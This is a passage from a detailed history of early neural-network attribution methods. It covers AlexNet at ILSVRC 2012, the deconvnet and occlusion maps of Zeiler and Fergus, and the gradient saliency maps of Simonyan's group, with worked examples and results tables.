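| Amsterdam | Colour descriptors and support vector machines | 29.6% |

In both entries the team averaged the probabilities from several networks. The 16.4% entry used five networks of the same design, trained only on the photographs the organisers supplied. The other entry added two networks with an extra convolutional layer. The team trained these two first on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's own images.

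The lower figure is correct for the winning entry, but 16.4% is better for comparing methods because the extra images may account for part of the difference. Zeiler and Fergus use 16.4%, as does the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). At that rate, the Toronto networks failed on about 9,750 fewer of the 100,000 test photographs than the runner-up, or 37% fewer. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within one percentage point of each other. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a third figure, 17.0%, for the test images of the 2010 contest.

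In a later analysis, ImageNet researchers found that SuperVision beat the Tokyo team on nearly all categories. SuperVision also won the localisation task, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. Its error was 34.2% without extra data, against 50.0% for Oxford. However, it did not consistently beat Oxford on a set of 239 classes whose objects are especially hard to locate.

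The localisation task is relevant to the history of attribution because, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain, the organisers added it in 2011 to test whether a program had learned what an object looks like or was relying on the object's surroundings. That was a year before AlexNet, when hand-designed features were still winning. But a box records only where the program places the object, so a program can draw it correctly around a dog and still choose the label because of the surrounding grass.

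Later results made it difficult to dismiss AlexNet as a fluke. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, all from convnets. Anyone who wanted the best classifier now had to use a model that nobody could interpret.

### The workshop in Florence

The organisers presented the results on 12 October 2012 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in Florence. Speakers from Oxford, Tokyo and Toronto gave talks in that order, with half an hour for discussion at the end. Krizhevsky's slides showed the design of the network, the 96 filters of its first layer, examples of its labels, and photographs that it treated as similar, but not what the later layers responded to. An early slide mentioned that a neural network computes a differentiable function of its input, a property on which most attribution methods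 came to depend.

Cardon and colleagues give the fullest account of the reaction, which opens their history. A computer vision researcher told them that the field's leading figures objected on the spot that the method could not work for recognising objects. He said they believed that "you have to know how to explain why you put the branches like that", and that a newcomer then arrived with "a big black box" and beat them all by ten points. When someone asked whether the model would give the same answer if the image moved, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered for him from the back of the room. When Li asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from those he had invented in the 1980s, LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

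The only source for the story is one anonymous man's recollection in March 2018, more than five years after the event, and he got some details wrong. He gave the errors of the three best rivals as 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%, but the official figures are 26.17%, 26.98% and 27.06%. He credited the network with 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. The 17% he gave for the winner matches the abstract of the Toronto paper but neither of the contest entries. He also said that Krizhevsky, a graduate student, was "like 17". By 2018 "black box" had become the standard complaint about neural networks, so he may have used the later phrase to describe the earlier event.

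Other recollections support parts of the story. Li wrote in her memoir that most researchers had regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had planned to miss the conference because she had a baby at home, but flew to Florence when she saw the result. Understanding AI describes a standing-room-only audience and cites Metz's report that LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Malik, who was also there, remembered that everyone was impressed. These accounts confirm the surprise and LeCun's intervention, but they concern the size and importance of the result, and only the interviewee mentions the complaint that nobody could explain the method.

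The organisers' slides from the day are much calmer in tone. Deng and colleagues list one promising technique for each year of the contest: a feature-coding method for 2010, improved Fisher vectors for 2011, and convolutional neural networks for 2012. They also ask whether there should be a contest in 2013.

If the interviewee remembered the mood correctly, people wanted researchers to justify each step in the design of a system. This is different from attribution, because a researcher could justify every step and still not know why the system had called a particular ladle a spatula.

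### How readable the older systems were

The designers of a SIFT system knew what its first stage measured because they had chosen it. Convnets were a clear step backwards in this respect, because researchers have to run experiments after training to discover what even the first stage measures.

The difference was smaller for a single decision. The final score in Oxford's basic system was a weighted sum, so anyone could calculate how much each of its roughly 270,000 inputs had contributed. But one of those inputs might record how far the patches in a photograph deviated, on average, from the 612th component of a statistical model, which means nothing to a reader. Such a system met Bau's first condition for a readable model, a simple computation, only in its last step. It failed the second condition, that the inputs have a meaning of their own. The Tokyo team then added up the scores of four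 such classifiers. Cardon and colleagues similarly group support vector machines with neural networks as methods that gained accuracy but lost intelligibility, a trade-off that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001.

One advantage of the older systems was that a Fisher vector is built from separate patches. Before any rescaling, a researcher could therefore divide a linear classifier's score among the patches and map the result back onto the photograph. A convnet's score cannot be divided this way because a nonlinear function follows nearly every layer. However, training a convnet already requires a backward pass, which needs only small changes to give the gradient with respect to the pixels. Training a classifier on top of SIFT does not involve the pixels, so the software did not need to calculate their gradients.

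In 2013, Carl Vondrick and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provided direct evidence that hand-designed features could mislead their users. Their project, HOGgles, turned a HOG description back into a picture. One of their methods learns a dictionary of HOG patterns and a matching dictionary of image patches. It expresses a new description as a mixture of HOG patterns, then combines the matching image patches in the same proportions.

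Vondrick's group applied this to cases in which a HOG-based detector had been confident but wrong. A patch of water that the detector had mistaken for a car, for example, could look very much like a car in the picture reconstructed from HOG. The group concluded that many such errors came from the choice of features, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them. People had used HOG since 2005 and knew exactly how to compute it, but they could not tell from the formula which different things it would make look alike.

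HOGgles is closer to feature visualisation than to attribution, because it shows what information the features keep but not which part of the water raised the detector's score. Still, it weakens the idea that researchers began to look inside vision systems only because convnets were opaque. Aditya Khosla, who co-wrote it, also helped organise ILSVRC 2012, so the same small community was studying both kinds of system. But HOGgles appeared after AlexNet, so it cannot show how much of this work there would have been if convnets had not returned.

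### Reasons for explanation in 2013 and later

Zeiler and Fergus open their paper with AlexNet's result, then note that researchers had little insight into how such models performed so well. They called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and argued that without such insight, researchers could only design better networks by trial and error. To support the second point, they used their pictures of AlexNet's first two layers to redesign it, and the new version made fewer errors.

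Their occlusion experiment had a narrower purpose, which was to test whether a classifier finds the object or just uses the context. The same doubt had already led the ILSVRC organisers to add the localisation task. They raise it as a natural question about image classification in general, but it became more pressing once a convnet was accurate enough for people to care about the answer.

Pictures of a network's features could also help to persuade sceptics. On 23 July 2013, nine months after the Florence meeting and before Zeiler and Fergus had released their paper, LeCun showed one of their visualisations in a lecture to illustrate his claim that a deep network learns a hierarchy of low-, mid- and high-level features. To an audience that had spent years designing features by hand, the image suggested that the network had found sensible ones on its own.

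Zeiler and Fergus do not mention trust, safety, or the rights of people affected by a decision as reasons for their work. Those motives were not new, since lenders had needed reasons for refusing credit in the early 1990s. But they had little relevance to ILSVRC, whose stated purpose was to label photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation, where a mistake would not deny anyone a loan.

By 2016 the stated reasons for wanting explanations had broadened. The paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining any classifier, was titled *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, and Lipton listed trust and fair decision-making among researchers' goals for interpretability. Two years later Cardon and colleagues, writing for social scientists about the biases of automated predictions, advised critics to spend less time on programmers' intentions and more on the training data, the network's design and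 the objective it is trained to meet.

AlexNet's success gave Zeiler and Fergus a scientific puzzle and an engineering problem, which they described within about a year. Concern about accountability became prominent in writing on image classifiers only later, when methods for explaining them already existed. This order of events matters for judging what AlexNet caused.

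## The deconvnet and occlusion maps, 2013

In November 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University released two methods for examining a convnet trained on ImageNet. The deconvnet turns the activation of a single unit into a picture of the pattern that caused it, and mainly shows what a feature map responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had built most of it before AlexNet, as part of an alternative to convnets. The occlusion map, the only one of the two that explains a particular label, records how the classifier's output changes as a grey square moves across a photograph.

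### From a rival model to a probe

A convnet starts with an image and computes feature maps from it. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, worked in the opposite direction. They described an image as a sum of feature maps, each convolved with its own filter:

image ≈ z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + z₃ ∗ f₃ + …

The filters f are the same for every image, while the feature maps z belong to one image. Many different sets of maps would add up to the same picture, so the researchers added a penalty that favours maps consisting mostly of zeros. For each image, their software searched for the maps with the lowest cost:

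cost = (λ/2) × (squared difference between the sum and the image) + Σ |z|

The number λ sets how much an accurate reconstruction matters relative to having few non-zero values. The formula contains no label, so the network can learn from any collection of pictures. In engineering, "deconvolution" means recovering a signal from the result of convolving it. The group borrowed techniques for the search from software that sharpens blurred photographs. After training on pictures of fruit and vegetables or of city scenes, the network had learned edges in its first layer, corners and curves in its second, and larger groupings such as parallel lines and boxes in its third.

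In a December technical report, *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Zeiler and Fergus (2010) wrote that convnets did well on handwritten digits but less well on harder images, partly because convnets need "an inconveniently large amount of labeled data".

*Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) described the next version of their model, which had max pooling between its layers. Pooling discards the position of each value it keeps. The model needs these positions to rebuild the image, so the researchers stored them in variables they called switches. Once the switches are fixed, a set sequence of filtering and unpooling leads from any layer down to the pixels. The researchers could pass a single strong activation through this sequence to find which part of the image it represented.

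They also tested whether the switches were necessary. Putting each value at the centre of its window instead of its recorded position made the rebuilt images jittery, and spreading it evenly over the window blurred them. Object recognition accuracy fell in both cases.

On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories, the 2011 model reached 71.0% accuracy with 30 training images per category. Two years later, Zeiler and Fergus took a convnet they had trained on ImageNet, retrained only its final layer on the same number of Caltech images, and reached 86.5%. When they trained the whole convnet on the Caltech images alone, it reached only 46.5%. Their 2010 complaint had been correct, and ImageNet had supplied the missing labels. By 2013 they no longer used the deconvolutional network for learning. They kept its method of mapping features back to pixels and attached it to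 a convnet to help people understand that convnet.

### Three steps back to the pixels

To make a deconvnet picture, the researcher runs a photograph through the trained convnet and chooses one activation, meaning one feature map's response at one position. The software sets every other activation in that layer to zero and passes the remaining value back through the network, unpooling, rectifying and filtering the signal at each layer until it reaches the pixels.

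Here is one 2×2 pooling region. The signal of 3 from the layer above is an arbitrary example.

```
feature map    largest value    switch       signal from above    unpooled

1  5           5                top right    3                    0  3
0  2                                                              0  0
```

On the way up, pooling keeps the 5 and the switch records that it was at the top right. On the way down, unpooling puts the 3 at the top right and fills the other three places with zeros. It uses the 5's position but not its value. The windows in Zeiler and Fergus's network are three by three and overlap, but the principle is the same.

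Rectification replaces negative values with zero. In the example, the 3 stays a 3, but a signal of −3 would become 0. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps in a convnet with ReLUs are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be negative either.

The last step applies the layer's own filters, transposed. Each value in the map spreads over the patch from which the filter originally computed it, in proportion to the filter's weights. With the toy picture's edge filter, whose rows are all −1, 0, 1, the single 3 becomes:

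```
-3  0  3
-3  0  3
-3  0  3
```

The software adds together overlapping patches from neighbouring values. In this case, the result is a left-hand edge, dark on one side and bright on the other, where the filter detected one.

The deconvnet treats pooling and convolution layers as the ordinary backward pass does, with unpooling and transposed filtering, but it differs at the ReLU. There, the backward pass blocks a signal wherever the forward response was negative and passes all other signals, including negative ones. The deconvnet blocks a signal if the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward response. In the version of the paper published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that their procedure resembles backpropagating one activation, and Simonyan's group had by then shown that it is nearly a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus had also tried the backward pass's rule and rejected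 it because the pictures were "significantly less clear". They did not report a test of which rule better reflected the network's computation.

A related problem is that the switches come from the photograph, so they carry detail from it into the picture whichever activation the researcher chose. The effect was already noticeable in 2011, when Zeiler and colleagues started from the same fourth-layer feature map and obtained quite different pictures for images of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner. They presented this as a strength, since one feature map could adapt to many objects. But it also means that a recognisable dog's face in a deconvnet picture is partly there because the photograph contained one. Later tests found that such pictures depend surprisingly little on the class under examination.

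### Pictures of five layers

Erhan's activation maximisation usually gave one synthetic image per unit, which does not show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. Zeiler and Fergus instead searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for the nine strongest activations of each feature map and projected each activation separately. For a random selection of maps in layers two to five, they printed the nine projections next to the matching patches of the photographs.

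The patterns became more complex from layer to layer. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer maps responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Some fourth-layer maps were specific to a kind of object or part, such as dogs' faces or birds' legs. Fifth-layer maps responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses.

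One fifth-layer feature map best shows what the projections add to the image patches. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common because their foreground objects all differed. In the projections, the objects mostly disappeared and the grass behind them remained. Someone who saw only the patches would probably not have guessed what the map detects. The example also shows that the network had learned to represent background, but not whether any class score depended on the grass.

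The researchers used the same projections to follow the network through training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. They concluded that a network needs to train until it fully converges, which took theirs 70 passes and about 12 days on a single graphics card.

They also tested whether a network gives the same answer when the image moves, the question that had puzzled Krizhevsky in Florence. They shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by varying amounts and measured how much the activations changed. Even small changes to the image greatly altered the activations in the first layer, but had much less effect at the top. The final output was stable when the image moved or changed size. Rotation generally did change the output, except for objects that look similar when turned, such as an entertainment centre.

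The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* says a major limitation of all such pictures is that their interpretation is subjective and usually rests on inspection by the method's own inventors. The grass map is persuasive because anyone can check it against the patches. The description of the fourth layer as "class-specific" is harder to check, since Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many maps fitted it. They also conceded in 2014 that each picture shows a single activation, while a class score depends on thousands of them acting together.

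### Redesigning AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show that their pictures could guide design better than trial and error. They rebuilt AlexNet, confirmed that it matched the reported performance, and examined its first two layers.

They found two faults. The first-layer filters detected either very fine detail or very broad patches of light and colour, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling a fine pattern too sparsely. Suppose stripes in a photograph repeat every 5 pixels. AlexNet's first-layer filters move 4 pixels at a time, so each step lands at a different point in the stripes' cycle. The filters' responses repeat only every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide. Moving 2 pixels at a time gives 2.5 samples per cycle, which is enough to avoid the error.

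The remedy was to shrink the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and to move them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The new second-layer pictures had no visible aliasing, and fewer of the first-layer filters were "dead". A single network's top-5 error on the 50,000 validation photographs fell from 18.1%, for the rebuilt AlexNet, to 16.5%, or about 800 fewer mistakes.

*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which calls the new network ZfNet, contrasts it with the "hit-and-trial" of earlier design and attributes the changes to the visualisations. The error rates show that the new design was better, but not that the visualisations were necessary, because somebody who simply tried smaller filters and shorter steps would have measured the same improvement. Testing whether they were necessary would require comparing designers who had them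 with designers who did not.

Several details of the paper also weaken the link between the pictures and the result:

- The fault in the first layer was visible without a deconvnet, in pictures of the filters like those Krizhevsky had shown in Florence. Only the aliasing in the second layer required the new method.
- The redesigned network differed from AlexNet in other ways. Its second layer also moved its filters 2 positions at a time, and its third, fourth and fifth layers were fully connected to the maps below, whereas Krizhevsky had left out some of those connections to fit AlexNet onto two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus did not measure how much each change contributed.
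- They obtained a further improvement, to 16.0%, by adding more feature maps to the three middle layers. They found it by training networks of different sizes and comparing their errors, in other words by trial and error.

The pictures probably did suggest where to look, since they drew attention to two settings among dozens, the step length and the filter size. The researchers also observed that a few first-layer filters came to dominate the rest during training, so they capped the filters' strength, which they described as crucial.

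### The 2013 contest and Clarifai

Zeiler entered ILSVRC 2013 twice, with Fergus as team "ZF" and alone as Clarifai, a company he had just founded. He told University of Toronto Engineering that he had left an internship at Google early because his models at New York University were doing better than Google's, and that he then began working on new ones in his apartment. ImageNet (2013) announced the results on 14 November. The best entries in the classification task, from ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), were:

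| Team | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Several networks, one with extra training data | 11.2% |
| Clarifai | Several networks, contest data only | 11.7% |
| Clarifai | One network, contest data only | 12.5% |
| National University of Singapore | Convnets combined with an older system | 13.0% |
| ZF | Five networks | 13.5% |
| Andrew Howard | Several networks | 13.6% |

The network in the paper was therefore not the winner, although the same man built both. In the 2014 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus describe their model as "some way short" of the winner.

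Zeiler credited deconvnet pictures with helping to choose the design of both entries in the summaries he submitted with them, which makes it difficult to attribute Clarifai's victory to the pictures. A single Clarifai network beat the average of five ZF networks by a full percentage point, and the published summary, which mentions 65 million parameters and ten days of training, does not explain why. Howard's result is the more useful comparison. He also started from AlexNet, and came within 0.05 percentage points of ZF by training on more varied versions of each photograph and combining networks that worked at different resolutions. His summary does not mention visualisation. His result shows that there was another way to reach about the same error rate, although this was not a controlled experiment.

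The contest still gave the pictures a large audience. The ImageNet (2013) programme for the 7 December workshop lists Zeiler's talk, on visualising and understanding convnets, first after the organisers' introduction. The audience had just learned who won and was likely to be interested in how he examined his networks.

Clarifai has since advertised, in *The Enterprise AI Platform*, that it won the "top five places" in 2013. All five were entries from the same one-man team. The company went on to sell image-recognition software to developers and raised $30 million in October 2016 (Lynley, 2016, *Clarifai Raises $30M to Give Developers Visual Search Capabilities*). In May 2026, the cloud-computing company Nebius announced that it was hiring Zeiler and his core team and licensing Clarifai's software for running AI models (Nebius, 2026).

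### Covering part of a photograph

The occlusion map is much simpler than the deconvnet. The researcher covers one part of a photograph with a grey square, runs the network, and notes the probability of the correct class. The square then moves a little and the network runs again, until it has covered every part of the image. Each value on the finished map is:

M(i, j) = probability of the correct class when the square is at position (i, j)

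A low value means that the network's output depended on what was under the square. The procedure resembles the sensitivity analysis that Klimasauskas recommended to programmers in 1991, but it changes a patch of pixels instead of a single input. It works on any image classifier, and because it makes a large change to the image, it can detect evidence that a derivative misses.

Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three photographs. The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top prediction remained "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that label dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball".

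The second photograph shows a car and is labeled "car wheel". The strongest feature map responded most to the lettering on the car, but the classifier relied most on the wheel. When the square covered certain parts of the image, the network's top prediction changed to "racer", "cab" or "police van".

The third photograph contains an Afghan hound and people. The strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. The network was much less confident about this image than about the Pomeranian. Depending on the square's position, its top guess changed to other labels, including "mortarboard", "fur coat" and "neck brace".

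Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates the object and "is not just using broad scene context". The maps support this conclusion for these three photographs. But Zeiler and Fergus did not explain how they had chosen the photographs, or count how often the network located the object in the other 49,997 in the validation set. A network could locate the object in all three and still rely on context for other classes, such as using water to recognise boats.

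They plotted the probability of the class rather than its score, so a drop on the map may reflect a rise in another class's score. In the Pomeranian photograph, readers cannot tell from the map how much of the drop came from weaker evidence for the dog and how much from stronger evidence for the ball.

The same experiment also checked the deconvnet. For each position of the square, the researchers recorded the total activity of the strongest layer-five feature map. The activity dropped when the square covered the region that appeared in the deconvnet picture, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too. This was a real test of faithfulness, because they changed the image and measured the network's response. However, it confirmed only that the pictures highlighted the right region. A shapeless blob over the dog's face would also have passed, so the test cannot show that the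 feature map responds to the eyes and noses in the pictures.

The main practical drawback is the cost. Zeiler and Fergus do not give the size of their square or the length of its steps, but a square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time is a reasonable example. On an image 224 pixels wide, it has

(224 − 32) / 8 + 1 = 25

positions across and 25 down, which makes 625 runs of the network for one map. Moving the square a single pixel at a time would take 193 × 193 = 37,249 runs. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

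The size of the square also affects the map. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one covers several things at once, so the map can't show which of them mattered. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, covering them one at a time changes little, and neither appears important on the map. Researchers later tried to avoid choosing a fixed square by using optimisation to learn the shape of the mask.

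### Eyes and noses of five dogs

Some older recognition systems had an explicit mechanism for matching parts of objects across photographs, such as the left eye in one face to the left eye in another. A convnet has no such mechanism, so Zeiler and Fergus used their last experiment with covered images to test whether it had learned to do something equivalent.

They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i, let xᵢ be the activations in a given layer for the original and x̃ᵢ those for the covered version. The change is

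εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They kept only the sign of each entry in εᵢ, which records whether covering the part lowered that activation, raised it or left it alone. They then calculated the fraction of signs that differed between each pair of dogs and averaged it over all pairs. If the signs for one dog are +, 0, −, + and those for another are +, 0, +, +, the fraction is 0.25. A low average means that covering the left eye, for example, has much the same effect on the network whichever dog it belongs to.

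| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Covering the eyes or nose changed the layer-five features more consistently across dog images than covering random parts did, and Zeiler and Fergus inferred that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence". In layer seven the difference almost vanished. They suggested that the upper layers may be distinguishing breeds, a task in which differences between dogs' eyes matter.

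The result for the eyes is fairly clear, but the margins for the nose and the random parts overlap, and five dogs make only ten pairs. The difference could also have a simpler explanation, the position of the masks. Layer five still has a spatial grid, so covering the same place in two photographs changes the same cells, whatever is there. Dogs that face the camera tend to have their eyes in roughly the same place. Zeiler and Fergus do not specify whether the random masks fell in a different place on each dog, but if so, the masks would have given less consistent changes for that reason alone. Layer seven has no grid, which would also explain why the difference disappears there. Zeiler and Fergus removed this experiment from the version published at ECCV in 2014 but kept the three occlusion maps.

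## Gradient saliency maps and guided backpropagation, 2013 to 2014

An occlusion map requires hundreds of runs of the network, and a deconvnet picture shows what activates one unit, not which pixels affect the label. In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their paper, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford published a method that measures every pixel's influence on a class score in one backward pass. They also synthesised images representing whole classes and showed that the deconvnet performs nearly the same calculation as the gradient. A year later, a group in Freiburg combined the two calculations into guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures that are harder to interpret.

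At the ILSVRC workshop that month, ImageNet's programme put Zisserman's talk, on class saliency maps, half an hour after Zeiler's.

### From a linear model to a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here, I is the list of all pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score.

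A convnet's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves almost like one. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the weighted sum that fits best there:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Consider a toy network whose input is a single pixel x and whose score is x². At x = 3 the derivative is 6, so the linear approximation is 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true score of 9.61, but at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. The derivative can therefore serve as the weights of a linear model, but only for small changes to one image.

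For a colour photograph, w has three entries for each pixel. The Oxford group ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three:

M(i, j) = the maximum over the three colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

A pixel with derivatives of −0.3 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.2 for blue gets a saliency of 0.3, the largest absolute value. Because the map discards the signs, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Baehrens and his co-authors had kept the signs in 2010.

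One backward pass is enough because a class score is a single number. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, wrote the derivative as a product of matrices, one for each layer:

∂S/∂I = p × J_L × … × J₂ × J₁

Each J holds the derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and p picks out the class. The backward pass multiplies from the left, so it carries only one row of numbers from layer to layer. Multiplying from the right would give the same result but take far more calculation, because it would carry a table with a column for each of the 150,528 inputs. A map for a different class needs a new backward pass.

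The Oxford group averaged each published saliency map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, just as they and many other teams at the time averaged a network's output when classifying a photograph. Each map therefore took ten passes, which is still far less computation than an occlusion map requires.

The example saliency maps come from randomly selected test photographs, which makes them better evidence than hand-picked examples. Each map is for the class the network ranked first, whether or not that class was correct.

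### Sensitivity and contribution

A saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a score is 0.5 × A + 2 × B, where pixel A has a value of 100 and pixel B has a value of 3. A contributes 50 points to the score and B contributes 6, but B is four times as bright as A on the saliency map because the map shows the weights, not the products. A black pixel, with a value of 0, contributes nothing to this kind of sum but can still be the brightest point on the map.

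Simonyan and his co-authors described the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They added that "one can expect" such pixels to lie on the object. This is plausible but does not follow from the formula. A patch of empty lawn could have large derivatives if the network would respond to a few dark pixels there as it does to part of an animal.

An occlusion map and a saliency map of the same photograph can disagree and both be correct, because occlusion replaces hundreds of pixels at once with a grey square, while the gradient measures the effect of very small changes to individual pixels. Later researchers found that gradients are often noisy and can be close to zero for evidence the network clearly uses.

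### An image for a whole class

The paper's other method uses the same derivative to show what a class looks like to the network in general. It searches for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. The penalty does the job of the fixed image length in Erhan's version of activation maximisation.

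In a linear model, the best image can be calculated without a search. The derivative of the expression being maximized is w − 2λI, which is zero when I = w / (2λ). With weights of 3 and −1 and λ = 0.5, the best image is (3, −1), the same as the weights. The saliency map shows these weights without their signs, so the two methods give almost the same picture. They differ more in a convnet because w changes with the image. The program has to compute a new gradient after each small step, and it may stop at an image that is better only than its close neighbours.

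The search began with an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because the Oxford group had subtracted that average from the photographs used to train the network. They added the average back at the end. The group noted that a single synthesised image captured several aspects of a class's appearance.

Both methods use the class score rather than the class probability, because lowering the score of "dog" would raise the probability of "cat" even if the score of "cat" stayed the same. The researchers also tried maximising the probability, but the results "were not visually prominent".

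For saliency maps, using the score has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Suppose a patch of spotted fur raises the scores of "leopard" and "jaguar" by the same amount. The patch will be bright on the map for "leopard", although it does not affect which score is higher. To see why the network scored "leopard" above "jaguar", a user would need the derivative of the difference between the two scores.

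### Locating objects without boxes

Simonyan and his co-authors tested their maps in the localisation task of ILSVRC 2013. Each of a program's five guesses had to come with a box, as *OverFeat* (2013), the paper on the winning system, explains. Russakovsky and colleagues give the scoring rule. At least one guess must name the right class, and its box must overlap sufficiently with a box that people drew around such an object:

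overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

A guess counts as correct only if the overlap exceeds 0.5. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the program's box is 30 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54, so the guess counts. At 40 pixels, the overlap is 0.43 and the guess fails.

A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so a box around the bright pixels could be much too small. The Oxford group therefore used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background by colour:

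1. The brightest 5% of pixels on the saliency map provide samples of the object's colours, and the dimmest 30% provide samples of the background's.
2. GraphCut assigns every pixel to the object or the background, according to which set of colours it matches and how its neighbours are assigned.
3. The program keeps the largest connected piece of the object and draws a box around it.

The group repeated this for each of the network's top five predictions. It had trained the network only on image labels and did not use the training bounding boxes that the organisers supplied.

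The table gives official ImageNet results for 2013 and 2012. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, estimates how often a system drew a good box when it had named the class correctly. It is approximate because a team could make different guesses in the two tasks.

| Entry | Trained on boxes | Classification error | Localisation error | Good box, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
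| Oxford, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| SuperVision, 2012 (contest data only) | Yes | 16.4% | 34.2% | 79% |
| Oxford, 2013 (saliency maps) | No | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | Yes | 15.7% | 29.9% | 83% |

The Oxford group pointed out that its simple method had a localisation error of 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for its own fully supervised system of the year before. However, an answer that names the wrong class counts as an error wherever the box is, and the group had also replaced its Fisher vectors with a much better classifier, a convnet. By the estimate in the last column, the saliency maps produced good boxes slightly less often than the 2012 detectors had, so the convnet's better classification accounts for the whole improvement.

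Maps from a network trained without bounding boxes still came within about three percentage points of detectors trained on them, which is impressive. There was little competition in the 2013 localisation task, though, as the only other team to enter was the New York University group behind OverFeat, which included Fergus and LeCun.

GraphCut also accounts for part of the result. Mahendran and Vedaldi later ran a similar test on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which the outline of the main object was known. When they gave gradient maps from AlexNet to GrabCut, a relative of GraphCut, it correctly labeled 82.8% of pixels as object or background. When they replaced the maps with the same blurred blob for every photograph, it still labeled 79.0% correctly. The maps had a clearer lead on a stricter measure, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 57.1% against the blob's 46.3%.

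Neither test measures faithfulness. If a network recognised cows by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and produce an inaccurate bounding box.

### How the deconvnet differs from the gradient

Simonyan and his co-authors also compared their calculation with the deconvnet for each type of layer. In the table below, X is a layer's input during the forward pass, K is a filter, and K̂ is the same filter flipped in both directions. G is the gradient passed down from the layer above, and R is the deconvnet's signal from that layer.

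| Layer | Gradient sent down | Deconvnet signal sent down |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | G ∗ K̂ | R ∗ K̂ |
| Max pooling | G, to the position of the largest value | R, to the position stored in the switch |
| ReLU | G where X > 0, otherwise 0 | R where R > 0, otherwise 0 |

The deconvnet and the gradient calculation use the same rules for convolution and for max pooling, where the switch stores the position of the largest value. Both start with the same signal at the chosen unit, so they stay equal until they reach a ReLU, and in a network without ReLUs the deconvnet picture would be the gradient.

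The proof gave the deconvnet a partial mathematical meaning, since every step except rectification computes a derivative. Gradients also extend the method beyond the convolutional layers whose activations Zeiler and Fergus had projected, because they can be computed for any unit, including the class scores in the final layer.

For this reason the Oxford group called the gradient a generalisation of the deconvnet. This overstates the relationship, since neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's. The proof also leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale responses relative to one another. The deconvnet passes signals through these layers unchanged, while the gradient does not, though Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the difference has little effect on the pictures.

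The ReLU rule, by contrast, has a large effect. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparisons, the gradient highlighted the region of the main object but produced a fuzzy map with little structure. The deconvnet reproduced edges and shapes clearly, but across most of the image, not just on the object. In their segmentation test, using deconvnet pictures labeled only 75.9% of pixels correctly, fewer than using the fixed blob.

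### A network without pooling

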